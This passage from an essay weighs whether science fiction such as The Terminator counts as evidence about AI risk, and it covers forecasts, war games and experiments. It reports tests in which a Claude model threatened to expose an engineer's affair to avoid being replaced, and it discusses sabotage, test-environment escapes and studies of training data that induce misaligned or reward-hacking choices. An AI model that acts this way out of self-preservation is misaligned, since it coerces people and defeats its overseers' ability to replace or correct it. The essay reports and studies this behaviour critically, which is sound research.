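| Competition between states | Destroying one research program only delays Skynet | Armed forces keep developing AI because their rivals do | Closely |
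| Malice | Skynet sees people as a threat | A system may harm people because they could interfere with its goal | Closely, though many viewers remember Skynet as hateful |
| Robot bodies | Androids and other machines hunt the survivors | A system could do great harm through computers and existing weapons | Badly |
| Time travel | Skynet sends a killer into the past | Nothing | Not at all |

The main dispute is about malice. In a 2018 interview, Yudkowsky complained, as Piper later did, about people who thought he expected computers to turn spiteful. He and others worry instead about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. skluug checked the films' dialogue and found that Skynet has a similar motive. In the first *Terminator* film, a resistance fighter explains that the network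 "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it defends itself. skluug suspected that the critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine calls humanity a plague.

skluug is right about the script. One person who had often repeated the complaint confessed in the comments to having only recently watched the sequel, and to being surprised by how close Skynet came to the real worry. But a comparison depends on what the listener remembers. AISafety.info, a website that introduces the subject to newcomers, gives the popular view of Skynet as malicious as one reason why many people in the field dislike the comparison.

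Yglesias was most impressed by the films' politics. In the second film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the catastrophe by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but in the third we learn that she only delayed it. He argued that sabotage would fail in reality too, because the American armed forces compete with those of Russia and China, and that an American ban on AI research would only give China the lead. The third film is not evidence for this, because its plot required Skynet to exist. His argument depends on how rival states behave, and there are real cases of that. A supporter of an international ban could cite treaties in which rivals agreed to limit a weapon. Each side would then be using an inductive analogy with an observed source, and they could argue about which cases are most like AI.

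The robots take up most of the screen time. Yglesias admitted that a person who saw the films 20 years ago may hear "AI risk" and picture an android in a leather jacket with a shotgun, when the relevant event is a missile launch that happens offscreen. That picture could lead to bad decisions, such as spending money to fight robots, or to a false sense of safety while real robots are clumsy. By Bartha's second condition, though, the lack of real androids or time travel does not spoil the analogy itself, because Skynet needs neither to start its war.

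Avoiding comparisons with *The Terminator* can also mislead people. skluug pointed to an article by the journalist Dylan Matthews, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." One of its scenarios came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had written about AI systems that seek influence. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that he had meant to include control of the military, and that this scenario was more like *The Terminator*. He was not sure whether the misunderstanding had led to the article's theme or resulted from it.

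skluug had called it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the resemblance for fear of sounding silly. After reading the comments, the author withdrew this as too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is largely subjective. One commenter had pointed out that engineers and officials are busy, and may conclude from a mention of the film that the speaker got the worry from it. Another had found that the comparison made the danger feel real to people, who easily set the time travel aside. These were personal impressions, and a third commenter sensibly suggested testing different messages on the public.

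The author also explained that Piper had offered an alternative on the podcast, the cigarette company Philip Morris. It is a real company whose conduct people have observed, so it could support an inductive analogy about how firms behave when they profit from something harmful. It would not help predict whether a machine will resist its operators. Piper may have been answering a question about companies, and skluug one about machines.

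AISafety.info recommends treating such comparisons "as illustrations rather than arguments". Its examples include King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who get exactly what they ask for and regret it. The Midas story is a quick way to explain how a machine could follow an instruction to the letter and ruin its owner. Some people think this failure has become less likely because current language models seem to understand what users intend, and others disagree. The story can help readers understand the disagreement, but resolving it requires evidence about how the models behave.

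### Whether a coherent story proves that something is possible

A more modest defense of *The Terminator* is that it shows an AI catastrophe is possible. "Possible" can mean that people can imagine a thing without contradiction, that the laws of physics allow it, or that people can build it. A funder needs to know whether people can build it, and preferably by when and at what cost.

Philosophers use stories to argue about what is possible. Michael Traynor's *Beyond the limits of imagination* (2021) retells Sydney Shoemaker's story about a universe with three regions. Everything in the first region freezes for one year in every three, in the second for one year in every four, and in the third for one year in every five. People in the other regions can watch each local freeze. Since 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5, the inhabitants work out that the whole universe freezes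 every 60th year. Shoemaker used the story to argue that time could pass without anything changing. If he was right, he found out something about the concept of time, but his story gives no reason to expect an actual freeze.

Imagination can mislead people even about what is conceivable. Traynor draws on an argument by the philosopher Peter Kung, who distinguished what a person pictures from what they stipulate about the picture. If you imagine a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it, your mental image may be the same as for a suitcase without a cat, and you have only stipulated that the cat is there. This does no harm, because everyone knows that cats can hide behind suitcases. But people can stipulate almost anything about an image, including something impossible, so Kung held that a stipulation is no evidence that the thing is possible. A film crew can show explosions and an actor with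 a metal skeleton, but the claim that a computer network became self-aware at 2:14 in the morning is a stipulation.

*The Terminator* may not be coherent. Yglesias has seen the first two films dozens of times and loves them despite their "inconsistent treatment of time travel paradoxes". An audience can follow and enjoy a plot without checking whether it contradicts itself.

Kung also warned against confusing possibility with lack of certainty. "Nobody has proved that AI won't destroy us" describes the state of our knowledge. He thought it would be odd if being unsure that something is false were evidence that it could be true. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of treating what we cannot picture as impossible. Traynor mentions that our inability to picture a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, does not make it impossible. Likewise, a skeptic who cannot picture how an AI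 system would defeat an army has not shown that it couldn't.

Real objects and events are much better proof than invented cases. Human brains are physical things, so physics allows something as intelligent as a person. The break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic prove that people can build AI models that escape from test environments, but they don't prove that anyone can build a machine able to defeat all of humanity.

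### Would the same argument pay for defenses against zombies?

One way to test an argument is to build another with the same structure and see whether the second one is any good. *Logical Analogies* (Govier, 1985) describes this method. The writer Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in many cases, because nearly all heroin addicts began with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. Since nobody would conclude that water is a dangerous drug, Podhoretz needed a better argument, even if he was right about marijuana.

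The argument for spending that starts from *The Terminator* has an equally awkward relative:

1. In zombie films, the dead rise and attack the living.
2. What the dead do in films, real corpses may well do.
3. If real corpses may well attack the living, people should pay to prepare.
4. Therefore, people should pay to prepare.

A person who would not vote for a zombie defense budget on these grounds should not vote for an AI safety budget on matching grounds. A more cautious version of the argument has the same problem, because zombies are also imaginable and would be a catastrophe, and Kung's point about uncertainty applies to them too. That version is what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument, one that goes straight from "this could happen" to a conclusion about what to do.

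The test does not refute every argument for spending on AI risk. Suppose a supporter cites the models that broke out of test environments and the lack of a reliable method for controlling more capable ones. Putting zombies into that argument produces a false premise, because no laboratory has reported a zombie escaping. To reject the original argument, a skeptic has to dispute what the incidents show or whether the proposed spending would help.

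The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, once told Americans to prepare for zombies. According to the CDC's Margaret Silver, in *Going Viral*, the agency asked its social media followers after the 2011 earthquake in Japan which emergencies they were ready for. Most named disasters such as floods and hurricanes, but some said zombies. Hurricane season was about to begin, and the communications staff saw a way to draw attention to advice that people usually ignore.

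In *Preparedness 101* (May 16, 2011), Ali Khan, who ran the agency's preparedness office, explained how to survive a zombie apocalypse. He recommended storing a gallon of water per person per day, nonperishable food, medicines, a battery-powered radio and copies of important documents. He also advised families to choose two meeting places, one just outside the house and one outside the neighborhood, and to plan several ways out of town. He noted that the first-aid kit would not help with a zombie bite but could be used to treat cuts during a tornado.

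Khan joked that popular culture had "given credence" to the idea that a zombie apocalypse could happen, but the CDC never claimed there was any chance of one. In 2012, after several gruesome crimes in North America set off talk of zombies online, the agency had to say that it "does not know of a virus or condition that would reanimate the dead" (quoted in Time's *CDC to America*). The emergency kit was always meant for real emergencies, so it is worth having even if there are no zombies. As Khan put it in the CDC's *Zombie Preparedness*, anyone well equipped for zombies "will be prepared for a hurricane, pandemic, earthquake, or terrorist attack."

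Advocates of spending on AI risk can apply the same check. If a city rehearses running its hospitals without computers and calls the exercise "Skynet Day", naming it after a fictional AI doesn't justify the cost, though the threat from human hackers may.

The zombie campaign was extremely successful as publicity. Silver reported that it cost $87 and that the post drew more than 2 million page views in a week. A few people complained about the use of public money. Charles Calisher (2021) wrote in *We can reject a zombie apocalypse* that they had missed the point, because the zombies were meant to attract readers who needed advice about natural disasters.

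It is less clear that the advice worked. *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015) reports an experiment comparing the zombie message with a serious one. According to the National Communication Association's summary, *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015), researchers randomly assigned students to read either Khan's post or the same text with natural disasters in place of zombies. Those who read about zombies were less likely to say they would get a kit, make a plan or look for more information. Carolina Angles' *Zombie Preparedness* (2017) describes another 2015 study, at Loyola University Chicago, in which students who had seen the zombie material did about as well on a preparedness survey as those who had seen the agency's usual messages.

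Both studies relied on students' answers, so neither shows how many people stored water and canned food. The campaign may still have done some good overall, because it reached people who would never have opened an ordinary page about hurricanes. But neither study found that zombies made the advice more effective for readers, and the experiment suggests that the joke made it less effective.

In April 2011, a month before Khan's post, junior American officers wrote the Department of Defense's *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* while learning the formal process for planning military operations. The invented enemy kept the exercise interesting and let the officers practice without using classified information or offending a real country.

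## How a film differs from a forecast, an exercise and an experiment

The officers who planned for zombies invented the enemy, but they had to work out the response using the military's ordinary procedures. A film, a forecast, a war game and an experiment can all start from the same invented premise, such as an AI system whose operators are about to switch it off, but they differ in who or what determines what happens next.

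| | What determines the outcome | Who may be surprised | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | The author | The audience | What the author could imagine and a studio would pay for |
| Forecast | The author, who agrees to let later events count for or against the guess | The author, once the date arrives | How far to trust the author's next guess |
| Exercise | The players, within rules that a designer sets | The designer and the players | Moves and reactions that nobody had thought of |
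| Experiment | The people or machines under test | The experimenter | How those people or machines behave in that situation |

People who invent a premise learn more from it when they don't control the result. The screenwriters of *2001* wrote both the astronauts' plan to disconnect HAL and HAL's response. A tester who writes only the plan and shows it to a working AI system can learn from the system's response.

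### How well science fiction writers predict

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how often people who think seriously about distant technology turn out to be right. *The track record of futurists seems fine* explains that he asked the firm Arb Research to look at predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. All three had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably thought about them carefully. Their fame also didn't come from correct predictions, so choosing them didn't guarantee a good record. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right by chance, and that person will be no better than anyone else at guessing the next toss.

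In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), Arb concluded that the three men's predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Arb scored only their nonfiction predictions, so the scores don't measure the accuracy of Asimov's robot stories. Asimov himself said he had no gift for prophecy. Big Issue retells his anecdote about "Everest", a short story published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit, in which he predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain.

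Some nonfiction predictions are hard to score too. In 1964 Clarke told the BBC that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might "one day" operate on patients in New Zealand. The prediction has no deadline, so events can prove it right but never wrong.

A hit rate also means little unless we know how likely the predicted events seemed beforehand. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its own record. Of 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial successes. A rate of 48% would be excellent if each event had seemed 10% likely, but very poor if each had seemed 90% likely.

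Forecasts given as probabilities can be checked against what happens, since about one in ten of the events rated at 10% should happen. But forecasters can cheat, as Jessica Dai writes in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. A forecaster who has guessed too low can deliberately guess too high later and come out right on average, without ever reporting what she believes.

### *AI 2027*, a story with dates

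*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed forecast that reads like a novel. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a committee votes to slow down and people survive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. After finishing a draft, they threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. His rewrite could have introduced good-story bias, but Kokotajlo said in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs.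 fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the events remained the team's best guess. He regards most fiction as dangerous to learn from because fiction writers are not trying to represent reality correctly.

He also called the probability of the exact scenario "extremely small", as the conjunction rule requires. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI as capable as people to arrive, but did not think it would probably arrive by then. One year can be the most likely even when most of the probability is on later years.

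People paid attention to *AI 2027* partly because of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in 2021. He anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American limits on exports of AI chips, but some of his dates were wrong. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the chip limits came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he had expected. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up but most of his political and cultural ones did not.

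#### What the critics said

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, told Reboot that she could not tell which claims in *AI 2027* its writers would stand behind, or what research of theirs supported each one. She also thought the smooth narrative made the future seem like something that happens to people, and would have preferred the team to point out where readers could change the outcome. Dai, her interviewer, expected that if an event dated November 2025 failed to happen, the team would reply that the general trend still held.

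*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal (2025), attacks the calculations behind the dates. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response, identifies the main target as the curve for the length of task that AI can complete. That length doubles at regular intervals on an ordinary exponential curve, but the AI 2027 team gave considerable weight to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

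The choice of curve makes an enormous difference. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. If every later one also takes six months, the length doubles ten times in 60 months. If each one instead takes 10% less time than the last, the total time for any number of doublings stays below 60 months:

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60

An AI system on the second curve could complete tasks of any length within five years, so a forecaster who assumes this curve without good evidence has assumed much of the conclusion. Eli Lifland, a member of the team, published a new model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

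The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also criticized the scenario. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, he wrote that he thought it was intended to stir up fear about AI, which he mostly applauded. The team said it was aiming for accuracy. If Marcus is right, readers should trust the forecast less, since a writer who wants to frighten people has a reason to choose frightening events. But anyone can check the forecast's dated claims without knowing the motive behind them.

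#### How the claims have fared

AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and again that August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, the best AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | The best score was 74.5% |
| In June 2025, a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached that value by October |
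| By the end of 2025, the top company's revenue is running at $18 billion a year | OpenAI's was about $20 billion |
| The top American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
| In mid-2026, China is about six months behind | The gap was about four months on one index |
| In mid-2026, China begins to merge its AI research under state control | The team had seen no sign of it by August |

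In February the team estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70–90%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario would take 16 months in reality. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because in August the team dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have raised the February estimate to 75%.

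The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no increase, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure. This is close to the response Dai had expected. Still, the team reported the miss, and other people were also checking the predictions. *AI 2027 Tracker*, by someone with no connection to the team, lists the evidence for and against each prediction and what would change the verdict.

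Most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that experts, the public and even superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, had expected progress to be slower than it was. The forecasting company FutureSearch studied the team's models in 2025 and considered the scenario far-fetched. A year later, one of its forecasters found many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality.

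Kokotajlo has repeatedly revised his expected dates as evidence came in, moving them later during 2025 and then earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. It counts programming as automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. *Terminator 2* sets Skynet's war in August 1997, and that date does not change with new evidence.

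These results are decent evidence that the team understands where AI technology is heading over a year or two, but much weaker evidence about the ending in which everyone dies. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, and the team warned that its uncertainty grew sharply after that, when AI would start to speed up AI research. The ending depends on politics, where Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario did badly and the story about China went wrong. It also depends on what very capable systems would try to do, which a programming benchmark does not measure.

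### A story that its authors do not call a forecast

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a story about an AI called Sable. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI tries various ways to gain power and then releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story "isn't a prediction". They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they made it easy to follow and therefore "more plausible, and thus less realistic". A true account of the future would contain strange details that readers would not believe.

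Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to illustrate what they mean, and they say their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's old complaint about generalizing from fictional evidence. If those arguments fail, the story cannot make up for them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the arguments are vague and that the book uses parables in place of evidence throughout.

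Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the ending is easier to predict than the route, because almost every route leads to the same ending. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories would be even more convincing. A hundred stories might well help a reader understand the claim, but they would not test it. The same two people would choose every route and write every ending, so the number that end in ruin would only reflect what they already believe. They invite doubters to write their own stories, and expect the happy ones to make AI unrealistically weak or easy to align. To judge whether that is unrealistic, readers would again need the arguments in the first part of the book.

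### What players can reveal

The war games behind *AI 2027* are the best evidence that an exercise can surprise its designers. In one game, players decided to have their advanced AI systems build a reliable lie detector. The designers had not thought of this, but they allowed it because it seemed possible. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that American and Chinese leaders could then agree to a treaty, because each side could question the other's officials every day about cheating. The president also used the machine to test his own people for loyalty. Many failed, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

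The players were better placed than a lone writer to think of the lie detector, because each was looking for a way to win and had to respond to what the others did. Writing a scenario in strict chronological order can have a similar but weaker effect. When Kokotajlo worked through his 2021 scenario year by year, he had to ask what chatbots would say when users asked them about their feelings, and he guessed that companies would train them to give bland answers. While writing another scenario at OpenAI, he realized that companies that fall behind in a race have a reason to start demanding safety rules.

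If 20 of 25 games ended in catastrophe, that would not show that the real chance of catastrophe is 80%. The players are not presidents, and no one dies if they gamble and lose. People who accept an invitation to a game about AI takeover may also be unusually worried about it. Most importantly, the designers decide what the AI in the game can do. The lie detector worked because they ruled that it did, and if they were wrong, the same error would affect every game that used that ruling. Counting the results of random games works in Go because the computer plays by the actual rules, but nobody knows enough about superintelligence to write accurate rules for a game about it.

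A funder can still use the game's idea of a lie detector. If reliable lie detectors would make an AI treaty enforceable, she can ask engineers and lawyers whether anyone knows how to build one, what it would cost and how a government might abuse it. Their answers do not depend on how often the game ended badly.

### Experiments about technology that does not exist

Psychologists can study part of that question by assigning people to different versions of a simulated future and recording what they do. *The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) mentions experiments on how people would treat one another if everyone had an automated lie detector. Such a device might make people quicker to accuse others of lying. The experimenters observe how people react to an invention, whereas a novelist decides how her characters will react.

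Years before the public could hail driverless cars, Rahwan and his colleagues began by asking people whom such a car should save if it could not avoid a crash. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. Other researchers have had hidden people play chatbots or robot bosses, because no machine could yet do the job. Experiments can produce findings that would be hard to sell as a film. In some studies, people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with another person, because they considered it acceptable to exploit the machine.

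The proposal answers a real difficulty. It is easiest to steer a technology before it spreads, which is also when people know least about what it will do. But Rahwan and colleagues see three ways for the results to go wrong:

- People may misjudge how they would behave in the future. If the description leaves gaps, some of them will fill the gaps with science fiction they have seen.
- The real technology may be different. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve the mind, and the field has not developed that way.
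- Society may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers.

They therefore recommend choosing technologies that already exist at least as a small prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. They advise against building experiments around civilization-changing AI scenarios and suggest studying narrower uses of AI instead. This advice rules out using the method to estimate existential risk, but the method could help predict whether people would obey a machine's orders or notice its mistakes.

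### Putting an AI model in an invented situation

Experimenters can also invent a situation and test a real AI model in it. In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a made-up company. Fortune (2025) reports that the model could learn from the messages that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model often tried to prevent its replacement by threatening to expose him. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a version in which the company is called Summit Bridge and the man is an executive named Kyle Johnson.

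The testers made up Johnson, his affair and the threat to the model, and they gave the model an easy way to blackmail him. But the model wrote the blackmail message itself, and it could have left Johnson alone. The test proves that the model could behave this way, which no scene with HAL could prove about any computer.

The blackmail test does not prove that the model would blackmail anyone in a real office. Few real inboxes contain both a plan to shut down an AI system and a secret that the system could use to stop it, so the model could resort to blackmail very often in the test and very rarely in ordinary use. Anthropic's own researchers suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) that the model treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model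 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

A model that is only playing a role may still cause harm. An actor who plays a blackmailer knows that the letters will not reach anyone, but a model with access to a real email account may continue the story by sending a real email. An employer could rely on the distinction between acting and meaning it only if it knew that the model could tell a test from an equally dramatic situation at work.

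The results can also be falsely reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of invented dilemmas much like the tests. Examples in which an AI simply declined to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person with an ethical problem produced a similar improvement.

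Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the tests. Sonnet's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from that training, Sonnet misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that had looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Testers therefore need many different situations, including some that the developers have never used in training. The resulting rates describe only those situations, and someone has to argue separately that real work resembles them.

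### When a story changes the machine

The explanation that Kutasov and colleagues gave raises the possibility that a story could help cause what it describes, which earlier critics of fictional evidence did not have to consider. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, some of it about machines that lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off. If the model learns that AI systems behave like this, it may do the same when told that it is an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises this concern and cites evidence that training a model on documents about reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) can induce reward hacking.

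Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the main training text to remove most text about AI, along with unfriendly portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus about 1% of specially generated documents, in which AI systems faced a choice and behaved either badly or well. These documents included science fiction and film plots, but also news articles, research papers and textbook chapters.

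They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI system designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to the system's own. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether what the models learned carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

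| Training text | Questions that the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than documents about badly behaved AI, which added six percentage points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others. Perhaps the web already contains so many texts about badly behaved AI that a few more make little difference.

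Before releasing a model, companies train it further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did best. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about bad behavior now did better than the ordinary one. One possible explanation is that later training can correct a fault more easily when the initial training data showed it clearly. The harm lasted in other versions, which were trained on the documents about bad behavior only near the end of the initial training.

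The models were tiny by current standards, and they chose between two written actions rather than carrying one out. Training each version took so much computing time that Tice and colleagues could not repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance. A more basic limitation for an argument about films is that they removed technical papers and news reports about AI along with the fiction, so no one can tell how much of the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing the fiction.

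Anthropic's evidence is more directly about stories. Kutasov and colleagues generated fiction in which AI systems follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants the model to have. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on many of them and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The researchers thought the model had "most likely" picked up its bad expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company making a broader claim, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The experiment does not establish either claim, because stories about good AI may help even if stories about bad AI did no harm. To find out, someone would have to train a model without the stories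 about bad AI and leave everything else the same. Kutasov and colleagues also blamed much of the problem on Anthropic's earlier safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to act on its own with tools.

So fiction can now carry some information about AI. A film's likelihood ratio could once differ much from 1 only if facts about the danger had reached the screenwriter. Now a film can also influence a model through its training data, and a silly plot could have the same effect as a wise one, whether or not the screenwriter understood computers. Someone who wants to know how a model will respond to a threat of shutdown therefore has a reason to look at the stories it learned from. Those stories can suggest what to test for, but the test results are much better evidence.

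These studies don't repair the argument for spending that starts from *The Terminator*. A supporter who relies on them is citing measurements of models, which support something fairly cheap, such as research on what goes into the training data. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good documents lowered a model's average score across seven tests of general ability by 2–4 percentage points. A skeptic who says the danger comes from films now has to consider that it could still be real.

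Kokotajlo, whose own scenario is one of the frightening stories, said in an interview with jasmi.news that companies should remove such stories, but that doing so would be a poor reason to feel safe. He compared a company whose AI would take over only if it had read about takeovers to the builders of a moon rocket with raccoons living in the machinery. He said the builders should take the raccoons out, but the astronauts should still not get on the rocket.

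## How stories change opinion and public spending

A story can change what people fear and what they are willing to pay for, even if it provides no evidence about the danger. Psychologists have three main explanations. Scenes from a story come to mind easily, imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and people who are absorbed in a story argue with it less. All three have some experimental support, though most of the experiments were about familiar subjects such as crime, elections and cable television.

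### What comes easily to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic, and Tversky and Kahneman studied it in *Availability* (1973). It usually works, because common things tend to come to mind more easily than rare ones, but it fails when an example is easy to recall for some other reason.

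Fame can make examples easier to recall and so make them seem more common. Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe an experiment that used a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and a second list with the sexes reversed. One group recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

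People can make the same mistake about things they have never seen. A club of ten can form 45 committees of two and also 45 committees of eight, because each choice of two members leaves a group of eight. Yet people gave higher estimates for committees of two, which are easier to picture. This example is closer to the case of a machine uprising, which nobody can remember but many people can picture because they have seen one on screen.

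Kitzmann and Mistele also cite a survey by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in which 80% of respondents thought accidental death was more likely than death from a stroke, although strokes killed about twice as many people as accidents did. Respondents also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed 20 times as many. Heavy news coverage of dramatic deaths is a plausible cause of these errors, but the survey could not separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the drama itself.

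An experiment by Karyn Riddle (2010) is better evidence of how television affects viewers. She showed groups of students programs that differed in how often, how recently and how vividly they depicted violence. The students who saw the most frequent and most vivid violence gave higher estimates of crime and police immorality. Since Riddle decided what each group watched, fearful people choosing violent programs can't explain the result.

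Availability can also make people worry too little. In 1962 Robert Kates found that people who managed flood risks seldom worried about losses greater than those from recent floods. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so someone who relies on memory will probably underestimate the danger if it is real. A film gives that person something to remember, but the vividness of Skynet's war in James Cameron's films is no guide to how likely such a war is.

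Having to think of more examples of something can make it seem less likely. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those who had to recall twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to think of so many. If AI risk works the same way, a person who has to list twelve ways that AI could cause a disaster may be less worried than someone who lists three.

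### Imagining an event

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups made similar predictions about the team's record.

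Some of the students also had to explain the outcome they imagined. This made no further difference, so the change probably came from picturing the event rather than from thinking of reasons for it. Picturing Carter's victory speech gives a student no information about how anyone will vote.

In 1982, W. L. Gregory and two colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Experimenters visited homes with information about a cable television service, telling some people about its benefits and asking others to imagine enjoying them. Two to six weeks later, someone offered the same people a free week of the service and a subscription. Propaganda for Change's *Imagine that!* (2015), a summary from a student project at the University of Warwick, gives the results.

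| Measure | People told about the benefits | People who imagined the benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of how likely they were to want cable | 3.83 | 5.26 |
| Average rating of how likely they were to subscribe | 3.37 | 4.53 |
| Accepted the free week | 41.5% | 65.8% |
| Subscribed | 19.5% | 47.4% |

A few minutes of imagining more than doubled the subscription rate. But the percentages are consistent with groups as small as 38 and 41 people, so the true effect could be much smaller. The two groups were also about equally likely to return a postcard asking for more details.

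The two groups gave similar answers when the experimenters asked whether cable television would become popular. Gregory and colleagues had expected this, because they had asked people to imagine only their own evenings. Imagining changed people's expectations about themselves but not about cable's popularity. Moreover, imagining an evening in front of the television can help people work out whether they would enjoy it. People already know they would hate Skynet's war, and imagining it doesn't help them work out whether it will happen.

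Gregory and colleagues also studied events that people do not choose. *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982) reports that people who imagined being arrested for a crime judged it more likely to happen to them. The explanation may again be availability, since an event is easier to picture the second time.

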